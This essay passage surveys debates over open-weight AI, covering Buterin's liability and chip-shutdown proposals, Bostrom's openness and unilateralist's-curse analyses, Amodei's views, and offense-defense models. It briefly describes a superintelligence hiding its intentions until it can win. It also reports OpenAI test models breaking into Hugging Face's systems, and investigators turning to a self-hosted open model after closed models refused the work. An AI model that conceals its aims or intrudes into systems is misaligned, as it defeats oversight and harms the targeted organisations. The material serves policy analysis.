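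Under that principle, a developer that publishes its weights might owe less tax than one that runs a closed service, because it gives up much of its control over the model. If the published model then helped an anonymous criminal, the victims might find nobody able to compensate them. Buterin thought this was manageable because the most powerful models would probably be closed. That assumption is weaker after Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot said rivaled the best closed ones.

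Buterin proposed holding the owners of hijacked equipment liable. If an AI hacked a laboratory and used its machines to make a pathogen, the laboratory would share responsibility for the damage. Every organization with dangerous equipment would have a reason to secure it, and regulators wouldn't need to predict which model might attack. But the rule could encourage concentration, because a small laboratory that can't afford the liability might move its work to one of a few large providers.

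More basically, liability deters only people who expect to be around to pay and have enough money to do so. No court can compensate anyone after a disaster that kills most of humanity. Even a much smaller disaster could cause damage worth many times what the defendant owns, and the damage beyond that amount wouldn't affect the defendant's decisions.

### A brake on the world's AI chips

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. A training run that normally takes three months would take two and a half years with a 90 percent cut and 25 years with a 99 percent cut. People could use the pause to prepare defenses, and he thinks a year of preparing as if for war could be worth a hundred years of complacency.

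He described a way to build the brake into the hardware:

1. Manufacturers put a secure chip in every industrial-scale AI machine, but not in consumer devices.
2. Each week, three major international bodies decide whether to publish a digital signature. At least one of them has no military ties.
3. A machine keeps running only if it receives all three signatures.
4. The same signatures unlock every machine, so the bodies can't stop one company and leave another running.

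Under this rule, all three bodies must agree to continue, and any one can order a stop. The rule resembles the reform proposed for Bittensor, where inaction also blocks a change, but here inaction would halt most of the world's AI. It deliberately makes each signer a single point of failure, which makes sense if running a dangerous system for another week is worse than a mistaken shutdown. A hospital that relies on a large AI service might consider the shutdown worse, and a government could use its influence over one signer to threaten everyone else.

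The all-or-nothing design addresses Buterin's worry about militaries better than a law would. An official can write a military exemption into a law, but the published signatures that unlocked a military's machines would unlock its rival's too. A military could still try to make or buy machines without the lock. Buterin relies on random inspections to detect that, but some military sites would be very hard to inspect.

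The brake depends on a concentrated chip supply. Very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so an agreement that binds them can reach nearly every large data center. If hundreds of independent factories could make equivalent chips, any of them could leave out the lock and sell to customers who wanted to keep running. Decentralizing chip production would otherwise fit d/acc's aim of spreading power, but it would remove the means of stopping AI in an emergency.

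Better decentralized training would also make a pause less effective. Buterin exempts consumer hardware because he doesn't want kill switches in people's laptops. But most contributors to the Pluralis run needed only a single graphics card. Their small model is no threat to the world, and a few hundred such cards are a trivial share of global computing. If the methods improved enough to train frontier models this way, however, people could keep training them on exempt hardware during a pause.

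Buterin can reply that concentrated manufacturing doesn't have to mean concentrated decisions. A few factories would install the locks, but three separate bodies would jointly control them, which is much closer to his ideal than a single government with an off switch. The manufacturers and their home governments would still have unusual power, since they could secretly produce unlocked machines for themselves. The three bodies would also be large institutions, and he used COVID-19 as an example of why not to rely on those.

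Buterin admits that both liability and the brake are temporary. He thinks that what someone can do on a supercomputer today will probably be possible on a laptop in five years. Anyone who applies the brake therefore has to use the extra time to build defenses that will work once the brake no longer does.

### Crypto money and ideas in AI safety institutions

Buterin funded AI safety before he had his own program for it. In 2021 he gave the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, his holding of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency whose creators had sent him the coins unasked. The institute recorded the gift at about $665 million. The money has funded grants, as well as doctoral fellowships in AI safety named after him. The institute also organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models.

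The ideas also spread through personal contacts. Buterin thanked Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, for feedback on the 2023 essay. Two days after the essay appeared, Nielsen (2023) praised it in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* for bringing together ideas that people often think are in tension. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, later assigned d/acc as reading.

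In 2024 Buterin discussed it at length with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with a large social impact. The interview's introduction directed listeners to a def/acc program at Entrepreneur First, an investor that helps people start companies. The program gave engineers a way to work on defense without joining a frontier AI lab or campaigning for regulation.

Startups can supply only some of what d/acc needs. Cleaner air protects people who never paid for it, and a company that publishes its vaccine recipe can't easily charge for it. Buterin acknowledges that avoiding central points of control "inherently frustrates many traditional business models". When he wrote in 2025, the leading projects in most d/acc fields were proprietary.

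He thinks crypto can help here through quadratic funding, a method he helped develop. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, with a common fund making up the difference:

total = (Σ_i √c_i)²,

where c_i is what donor *i* gives. If one person gives $100, the project gets $100. If 100 people give $1 each, it gets $10,000. The formula favors projects that many people value over those that one rich person likes. But in practice, Buterin concedes, it turns into a popularity contest, and unglamorous software that everything else depends on gets little. It also invites one donor to pose as many, the same trick that defeats a cap on stake in a token network.

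In his newer design, deep funding, jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. Competing teams submit AI models to fill in the thousands of comparisons the jurors can't make. The system favors the models that best match the jurors' answers, so humans still set the standard.

### Verdon's case for going faster

In 2026 Buterin debated Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who heads the computing company Extropic and founded effective accelerationism (e/acc) under the name Beff Jezos. The debate first aired on March 25 as a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) and was re-released on April 9 as a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Both men worry about monopoly. Verdon thinks the best remedy is broad technological acceleration, according to a summary from the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC.

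There is a good case for that view. An authority that could switch off 99 percent of the world's AI chips would have more power over AI than any company has now, and might never give it up. A slowdown would also mainly restrain those who obey it, which matters if Buterin is right that militaries are the most likely source of disaster. Fast progress can weaken incumbents. If someone invents a chip that does the same work for a hundredth of the cost, the company with the largest stock of old chips loses most of its advantage. And every year of delay postpones medicines that would save lives, as Buterin himself has emphasized.

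Buterin said in his interview with 80,000 Hours that whether acceleration prevents monopoly depends partly on how AI grows. If every developer's AI improves exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead gets larger. In the worst case, someone discovers a sudden leap and pulls away before others can copy it.

For example, take two developers with capabilities of 1.25 and 1. If both double every year, the leader is still 25 percent ahead after ten years. Now suppose each one's growth rate rises in proportion to its capability, so that dx/dt = x². When the leader reaches 10, the other has reached only about 3.3, a third as much. Under those conditions, accelerating everyone would produce the monopoly Verdon wants to prevent, unless ideas and computing power spread faster than the leader could use them.

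Even in Verdon's favorable case, competition would address only monopoly. Many equally matched developers could still face attacks that none of them could stop, so Verdon also needs a reason to believe that defense will keep up without special help. Buterin has to explain how a body strong enough to enforce a pause would remain accountable. His three-signature proposal is an attempt to do so, but no government has adopted it.

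### Against a race led by the most careful laboratory

In November 2026, Francis (2026) reported in *Crypto Bubble Check* that Buterin backed a slowdown in the race to build AI data centers. CryptoSlate quotes an earlier statement in which he pleaded "No $7T server farms plz" and recommended open models on consumer hardware as a hedge against a few servers mediating most human thought.

On November 28, Buterin discussed his disagreement with Scott Alexander, the blogger who had criticized OpenAI's openness in 2015. Alexander had argued against a strategy called SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), in which people who think their AI company is endangering the world resign and warn the public. Alexander wanted to keep open what he called Plan C. Under this plan, companies that take safety seriously would race ahead, pause together just before AI became extremely dangerous, use their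 lead to make one system safe, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up.

Buterin argues that this amounts to the same plan as openly nationalist calls for American dominance, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good side build the dangerous thing first. He also uses Alexander's own earlier praise of logical debate against him. Alexander had called debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Plan C fails that test because a reckless laboratory can call itself careful and race just as hard. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports his prediction that if several laboratories followed the plan, each might see the others' speed as a threat.

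Alexander's position is less aggressive than this may suggest. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he says he would most like a mutual pause that includes governments, and failing that, a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that the companies might fail to agree. Mowshowitz (2026), who is very critical of Alexander in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, also says that Alexander still supports a global pause. So Alexander and Buterin disagree mainly about what careful people should do if nobody else will stop. Buterin has the better argument about how Plan C would look to rivals, but Alexander can fairly ask what would protect the world if the careful people left and the reckless ones carried on.

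Buterin still favors spreading defenses. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he combines this with public access to models, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. He sympathizes with open-weight laboratories in China and elsewhere because they reduce the closed laboratories' advantage and give more people defensive tools. Attackers get the weights too, so by his own 2025 standard, releasing them is safe only if defenses can keep pace.

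He also suggested a "transparent sandbox" that would physically split a model's weights among several jurisdictions, so that no organization held the complete set. Like the weekly signatures, it would be a form of joint control, and it can't work for a model whose weights are already public. Joint control and open weights are compatible if he applies them to different models. His earlier statement called for stricter rules on large models than on small ones, but his complaint about SB 1047 was that such thresholds go out of date almost as soon as lawmakers set them.

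## The case against spreading powerful AI

The Plan C that Buterin criticized rests on Scott Alexander's wish to keep careful developers in the lead. That wish goes back to December 2015, in OpenAI's first week, when Alexander answered Musk and Altman with a parable. Some well-meaning people in the 1920s worry that one country will monopolize the atomic bomb, so they invent a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from the engine of a Model T Ford. Unless the builder gets everything exactly right, it destroys half the planet. They send instructions to every household, which ends the danger of a monopoly, but both halves of the planet are destroyed within a week.

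Musk and Altman's interviewer had asked about a villain, Dr. Evil, but Alexander was more worried about accidents. He thought humanity would be doing better than it had a right to expect if anyone, even Dr. Evil, could control the first superintelligence. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Skipping the tests is faster, so Dr. Amoral wins any even race. Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers have joined the careful team and given it a head start. But if Dr. Good publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and switch on the AI while Dr. Good is still testing.

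Alexander granted that sharing makes sense if AI improves slowly and obeys its owners. He feared a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from being no smarter than a cow on January 1 to proving the Riemann hypothesis by February 1. Developers would learn little about the superhuman system from testing the cow-level one. So far, several developers have released steadily stronger models over a period of years. This is closer to the slow progress under which he thought openness made most sense, though a sudden jump could still come later.

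He had less to say about power. He expected the government to break up or regulate any AI company that grew too strong. He thought a company could escape this only if its AI improved too fast for the government to react, and he argued that in that case, giving everyone the research would help Dr. Evil too. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of a private monopoly, but not to the fear that the government itself will use AI to dominate its citizens.

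### The same worry inside OpenAI

On January 2, 2016, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis emailed Alexander's essay to Musk, warning that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" and might increase the risk to the world. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from court documents in Musk's lawsuit. Hassabis ran the laboratory OpenAI had set out to rival, so he had other reasons to criticize its strategy. But Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, largely agreed with him.

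Sutskever wrote that if a hard takeoff occurs, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything helps "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware". He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He thought the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that OpenAI didn't have to share the science. Sharing was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", he wrote, and Musk replied "Yup" to the message.

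OpenAI (2024) quoted this exchange to show that Musk had never expected it to open-source AGI. The quotation omits the remark about recruitment that comes next. In that remark, OpenAI's research director privately defended openness as a way to attract staff, three weeks after the founders had told the public that wide access would protect people.

### Bostrom's analysis of openness

Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had influenced Alexander, made the argument more precise in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He separated the control problem (how to make AI do what its designers intend) from the political problem (how to get the people who control it to use it for the common good).

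If all developers have the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the lead. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system works. A developer with a year's lead can add it and still finish first, but one with a month's lead would be overtaken if it did. The same goes for a mechanism that makes the AI run a hundred times slower. Having more competitors also makes it more likely that one of them will go ahead without safeguards, and harder for all of them to agree to wait.

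Bostrom also doubted the OpenAI founders' hope that many AIs would keep one another in check. He pointed out that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once lived alongside them. AIs built from the same published code might all have the same flaw. If a balance among AIs did help, a single developer might be better able to create one by building several AIs of equal strength.

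But he granted that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolize the benefits of AI, and he considered almost any increase in openness desirable in the near term. Openness also lets outsiders correct a developer's wishful thinking. He thought this mattered more for safety than for performance, because developers soon find out if they have overrated an AI's abilities but may not find out if they have overrated its safety. And if openness leads developers to expect a share of the gains whoever wins the race, they have less reason to cut corners on safety.

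Many of these benefits don't require anyone to publish a model. Bostrom thought sharing safety techniques was clearly good as long as it didn't give away too much else, and he generally welcomed openness about a project's goals and governance. A company can do both while keeping its weights private.

He also considered the plan Sutskever had described, to start open and close later. It offers the early benefits of openness without making the final race closer. But a laboratory that can close whenever it likes has not credibly committed to sharing advanced AI, as OpenAI's later history shows, and such a commitment was one of the main reasons to want openness.

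Bostrom called his conclusions tentative, and people who worried about AI safety didn't all share them. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported disagreement within the field and described the fear of concentrating the power to create AGI as justified. Bostrom also wrote mainly about the continuous publication of research and source code. Finished weights give a rival less help with building the next model, so his argument about the race applies less strongly to open weights than to open research.

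### The unilateralist's curse

Even well-meaning developers can release a dangerous model. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) assumes that everyone involved wants what is best for the world. Suppose several developers have similar models, and each will publish only if it estimates, with some error, that publishing would do more good than harm. If publishing would in fact be harmful, most of them may judge correctly and do nothing, but if even one wrongly expects more good than harm and publishes, the harm affects everyone.

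Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

Let V be the true value of an action, which is negative if the action is harmful, and let F(x) be the probability that someone's error is below x. Then the probability that one person mistakes a harmful action for a good one is

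p = 1 − F(−V),

and the probability that at least one of N people does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 16 percent chance of getting it wrong. The chance that at least one person does is about 50 percent with four people, 82 percent with ten, and 97 percent with twenty. Many people could have released rabbits in Australia in 1859, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought a few rabbits "could do little harm".

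Bostrom and his co-authors propose that people in this position become less willing to act alone, until the group no longer leans toward action. They can share what they know before deciding, ask whether the action would still look good if everyone else had judged it harmful, or defer to a law or a majority vote. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar set guidelines the next year.

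If five developers vote, with the same errors as before, there is only a 3 percent chance that a majority will wrongly favor publishing, compared with a 58 percent chance that at least one will. The curse is therefore an argument against letting many parties act alone, and for decentralized control, in which they must decide together. But if any one party can block a decision, the most pessimistic decides for everyone, as with vetoes in the UN Security Council. Buterin's brake on AI chips, which any of three bodies could apply by withholding a signature, would have this problem. A vote among AI developers would also leave out nearly everyone else, and Bostrom and his colleagues ask whether a vote should include people who can't carry out the action but would suffer from it.

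The three philosophers admit that history doesn't clearly support them. People who defied their peers have often done good, as Daniel Ellsberg did when he leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its reply on that admission. Bostrom and his colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have usefully offset too much deference to authority. The historical record is also a limited guide to AI, because good results from publishing things that could never have killed millions of people are weak evidence about publishing something that could.

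### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Some technologies might be so destructive that a single bad decision could cause a catastrophe. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can undo an invention. Nuclear weapons were gray because they need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If people could have built a bomb from a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery, governments could hardly have kept it from anyone who wanted one.

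Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in the world's economic output that lasts over a decade.

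Bostrom compares two weapons that would each take five semi-skilled people a year to make. If the weapon is a small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it is a pathogen that can kill billions after a single release, civilization would probably fall within a few years. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to cause such destruction and couldn't be deterred, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, since one willing person would be enough for some weapons.

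Spreading powerful AI could let five semi-skilled people do a task that now takes rare expertise. This also challenges Buterin's d/acc. Bostrom agrees that protective technologies should come before destructive ones, a principle he set out in 2002. But he notes that this order is not a lasting solution if protection remains much harder than destruction.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The general remedy he describes would severely restrict freedom. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI would check the recordings for suspicious activity, and officers would intervene. At about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of world output. Bostrom deliberately says almost nothing about the drawbacks because he considers them well known. One drawback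 is that whoever ran the system would have the kind of power that advocates of decentralization fear.

He also lists milder measures against particular dangers. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a DNA synthesis machine. A closed AI model works in much the same way, because people can use it without having their own copy, and the provider can refuse dangerous requests. If such limits on a few technologies worked, they would weaken the case for watching everyone.

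### Adding up small risks

The formula for the unilateralist's curse also applies to deliberate attacks and accidents. If a million people each hold a powerful AI, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe with it, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent. If only ten people hold one, and each has a 1 percent chance, the total chance is about 10 percent, even though each holder is 10,000 times as likely to cause a catastrophe.

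These numbers are invented, and different ones can reverse the ranking. If the ten holders are rival governments or companies in a race, and each has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 89 percent. The ten become more dangerous than the million once each one's risk passes about 9.5 percent. And if each of the million has only a one-in-100-million chance, their combined risk falls to 1 percent. So the arithmetic can't show that fewer holders are safer without evidence about how dangerous each holder is.

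The calculation also leaves out defense, counting everyone only as a possible attacker. If wide access helped people stop nine out of ten attempts, the chance of a catastrophe with a million holders would be about 10 percent, the same as with the original ten holders.

Whether the holders' risks are independent matters just as much. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that AI makes some terrible weapon easy to build. If it does, each of the million holders has a one-in-10,000 chance of using it. Otherwise, nobody can do any harm. Each holder's average risk is still one in a million, but the chance of catastrophe is now about 1 percent instead of 63 percent, because catastrophe is nearly certain if the weapon is easy to build and impossible if it isn't. Flaws shared by copies of a model would link the holders' risks in the same way.

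Finally, the catastrophes may not be equally bad. One of the million might kill a thousand people, while one of the ten might start a world war or set up a permanent dictatorship. Comparing only the probabilities, 63 percent and 10 percent, would then be misleading.

### Amodei's statement on open weights

On July 27, 2026, three days after the industry's open letter, Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but wouldn't stop criminals from using them.

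He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. That danger doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army and security services. He wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to stop Chinese companies from using the outputs of American models on an industrial scale to train their own. These measures are meant to prevent one concentration of power, but they would leave the most capable AI in the hands of a few American companies and their government.

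Misuse and loss of control are Amodei's second concern. He thinks open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones because developers can't easily apply safeguards, monitor use or withdraw a release. He therefore wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He adds that testing would have to be global and include China to be effective.

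Amodei accepts the letter's points about competition and customer control, but he doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Biology worries him most. Sufficiently capable models might let attackers use widely available materials to quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons, while defending against them would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine program.

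He wants testing to settle such questions. Tests can measure what a model can do, including after someone has removed its refusals, but they can't easily measure how fast a country could make and distribute a vaccine. The statement doesn't say what should happen to an open-weight model that fails. If its developer can't remove the dangerous ability, a rule requiring models to pass would in effect forbid publishing its weights. Such a rule is much narrower than a ban on open weights, but it could still affect all the most capable open-weight models.

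Anthropic sells closed models, so free alternatives threaten its business. The limits Amodei wants on chips and on copying would also hold back some of its competitors. Mandatory testing would cover Anthropic's models too, but a large company can bear that cost more easily than a small one.

### Alexander's change of mind

In August 2026, Alexander wrote in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that he was neutral on open weights. He explained that in 2015, he and other critics didn't yet know how much AI would depend on computing power. They assumed it would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who had them could become a frontier laboratory. In fact, people who download a model can use it but can't build a better one without huge clusters of chips.

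This is a good reason to worry less, though "can't improve it" is too strong. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 from another company's open base model, and Alexander himself notes that anyone can retrain a downloaded model to hack. The protection would also weaken if low-communication training let scattered groups gather far more computing power than they can now.

Alexander estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones. If closed models were under control but open ones were dangerous, the developers of the closed models would have about six months to warn people and prepare. Bostrom's imaginary safety mechanism also took six months, which leaves no margin if the work runs late. The gap may also be smaller. Moonshot said its open-weight Kimi K3 rivaled the best closed models, and Amodei thinks training on American models' outputs can bring Chinese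 developers within a few months of the lead.

On misuse, Alexander thinks governments hate to prepare for disasters but react strongly, even excessively, once one has begun. So he would spend political effort on early action only where waiting for the first small disaster, or "foreshock", would be too late. He thinks that is true of an AI takeover, because a superintelligence would hide its intentions until it could win, but not of hacking. If criminals use open models to cause billions of dollars in damage, he expects governments to ban the models long before the internet collapses.

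He makes a similar argument about bioterrorism. Among the attacks by non-state groups on Wikipedia's list, the median number of deaths is zero, and he expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times as effective. An anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one would make governments panic. But open weights could leave people as "free yeomen" instead of "corporate serfs", and he thinks their advocates deserve a chance to prove him wrong.

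### Waiting for the first disaster

The argument works best for cyberattacks, which are frequent and often do damage that people can repair. Biological attacks are rare, and Alexander admits that there might not be any between the point when AI makes them slightly deadlier and the point when it makes them enormously deadlier. Suppose AI doubles the deadliness of an attack every three months. Going from twice as deadly to about 1,000 times takes nine doublings, or 27 months. If serious attempts occur at random about once every two years, there is a 32 percent chance that none will happen in that time to serve as a warning. If deadliness doubles every month, the period shrinks to nine months and that chance rises to 69 percent.

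Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. If AI raised the rate to two attempts a year, the chance of no warning would fall to 1 percent in the slower case and 22 percent in the faster one. That is much better, but 22 percent is still high if the next attack could kill millions. An attack would also serve as a warning only if investigators discovered that the attacker had used AI.

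Contagious diseases make gradual warning less likely. Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, so a somewhat better anthrax attack does somewhat more harm. If each patient with a contagious disease infects 0.6 other people on average, an outbreak that starts with one person ends after about 2.5 cases. But if an attacker doubles that rate to 1.2, the outbreak can keep growing until immunity or countermeasures stop it, so the first attack anyone notices could be the catastrophe.

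Even a timely warning may not be enough, because a ban on new releases can't recall the copies people already have. Alexander's approach is safe only if every model published before the ban is too weak to cause the larger disaster, even after people retrain it and give it better tools. The ban would also have to reach developers abroad, and by his own account the best open-weight models come from China.

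## Does wide access help defenders more than attackers?

AI copies that nobody can recall are less of a problem if they help defenders more than attackers. OpenAI's founders assumed in 2015 that wide access would favor defenders, and the signatories of the July 2026 letter made this claim their main answer to misuse. Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to favor attackers. Each side may be right about a different field. For example, an AI may help a programmer close a security hole in an afternoon but do little for a doctor facing a virus that has no vaccine.

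### What tips the balance

In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest versions of GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent text, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) found that critics of the delay had borrowed their arguments from computer security. The critics argued that attackers would build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it.

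These arguments work for software because a programmer can often write a fix for a flaw within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to millions of machines. Attackers could also often have found the flaw themselves, so they learn little from its publication.

Other fields lack some of these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that offices and hotels use, and the only complete fix was to replace the system. Some viruses, such as HIV, still have no vaccine.

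Five features of a field largely determine who gains from wide access. The entries here are rough, and each has exceptions:

| | Speed of harm | Warning | Is there a fix? | How fast the fix spreads | Can people undo the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in maintained software | Hours to weeks | Good if a defender finds the flaw first | Usually | Days to weeks | Often, though stolen data stay stolen |
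| Flaw in locks or old devices | Hours to weeks | Good if a defender finds the flaw first | Sometimes only replacement | Years | Often |
| Contagious pathogen | Weeks to months | Poor if early cases look ordinary | Not for every virus | Months to years | No |
| Faked intimate images | Minutes | Almost none | Only partial | One website at a time | Rarely |

Publication also helps some attackers more than others. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are skilled enough to use a published discovery but not to make it themselves. A capable AI model can do much of the practical work that a research paper leaves to its readers, so publishing the model's weights may bring far less skilled people into the zone.

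### When both sides get better tools

Wide access improves the tools of attackers and defenders together. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides invest more. For software, they counted the flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't:

S = min(N, A) · (N − min(N, D)) / N.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find some of them at random. If each finds ten, the defender will miss, on average, nine of the attacker's ten. If each finds 50, the defender will miss about 25 of the attacker's. If each finds 90, that number falls back to about nine, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has no flaws left to use. Better tools for both sides therefore help the attacker at first, but they help the defender once each side can find more than half of the flaws.

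The same thing can happen on a battlefield. A short wall leaves gaps that an attacker can march through, but once the defender can cover the whole border, extra troops no longer help the attacker find an opening.

The formula also shows why timing matters. If both sides get the same tool on the same day and work at the same pace, they pass through the dangerous middle stage, where the attacker holds 25 unknown flaws. If defenders get the tool first and fix 90 flaws before attackers start, the attacker can hold at most the remaining 10. This is a reason to give defenders access before publishing the tool.

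One of Garfinkel and Dafoe's refinements helps the case for open weights. If the two sides tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better than the formula predicts, because the defender can fix a flaw that both know about. Attackers and defenders who run the same model will probably find many of the same flaws.

But the model assumes that nobody adds new flaws while the search goes on. In the long run, defenders have the advantage only if they find most flaws faster than programmers create them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the result also depends on companies investing in defense. If an attacker finds 50 flaws in a small hospital's systems and the hospital never looks for any, all 50 stay open. A free model helps the hospital only if someone there runs it and installs the fixes.

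The reassuring later stage also requires that defenders can close every opening. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defense meets the conditions for it. Biology may not meet them either, since discovering that a pathogen is possible doesn't protect anyone from it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein model that still can't easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker model. In such a field, defenders could lose even if they have better AI than the attackers.

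### Risk compared with what?

Attackers already have search engines, textbooks and older hacking tools, so a dangerous answer from an open-weight model may add nothing to what they could find elsewhere. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging releases by their marginal risk, which is the harm they add beyond closed models and existing technology. An analyst would work through six steps:

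1. Name the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Estimate the risk without open models.
3. Describe the existing defenses.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

When they checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list, they found six incomplete. Those six might still have been right about the danger, but on their own they hadn't shown that open models increased it.

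They then applied the method to two threats. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low, because attackers had long used such tools and defenders could use AI too. For faked sexual images of real people, they found a considerable marginal risk. Wide access had already helped abusers more than victims, because users had adapted open image models to depict particular people, the models could run on a phone, and victims had few defenses beyond asking websites to remove the pictures.

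The judgment about software dates from February 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that anyone had maliciously used an open model to find flaws. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the newest tools and that improving models wouldn't change the balance dramatically. Models have since improved so much that their conclusion can't settle the question, though the six steps are still useful.

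Measuring marginal risk has a weakness when developers compare each new model with the last one. In August 2025, before publishing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained private versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a determined attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that these versions performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" danger level in both fields. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that on most biology tests another open-weight model already scored about as well.

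Testing the most dangerous version of a model is much more informative than testing the version that refuses harmful requests, since nobody can make attackers use the latter. But if ten successive releases each raise a risk by 10 percent, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small while the total risk grows 2.6-fold. Shevlane and Dafoe had warned against excusing a publication because someone else would soon publish the same thing, and suggested asking what decision one would want the whole field to make. OpenAI's comparison with o3 avoids part of the problem because it uses a fixed level of danger, which doesn't rise whenever a competitor publishes a stronger model.

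### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to separate serious alerts from routine ones, detected the intrusion. The security team then had to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded actions.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first sent the logs to leading models through their developers' services. The services blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

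The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. It helped them reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days. They also avoided sending another company the attacker's data or the passwords and keys mentioned in the logs.

This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that no outside provider can restrict, but weaker evidence about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers overall. The attack came from OpenAI's models, including a prototype that the company never meant to release, so in this case open weights helped only the defenders. But a criminal could run GLM 5.2 just as easily. Hugging Face also had the staff and hardware to set up a large model during an emergency, which many victims wouldn't have.

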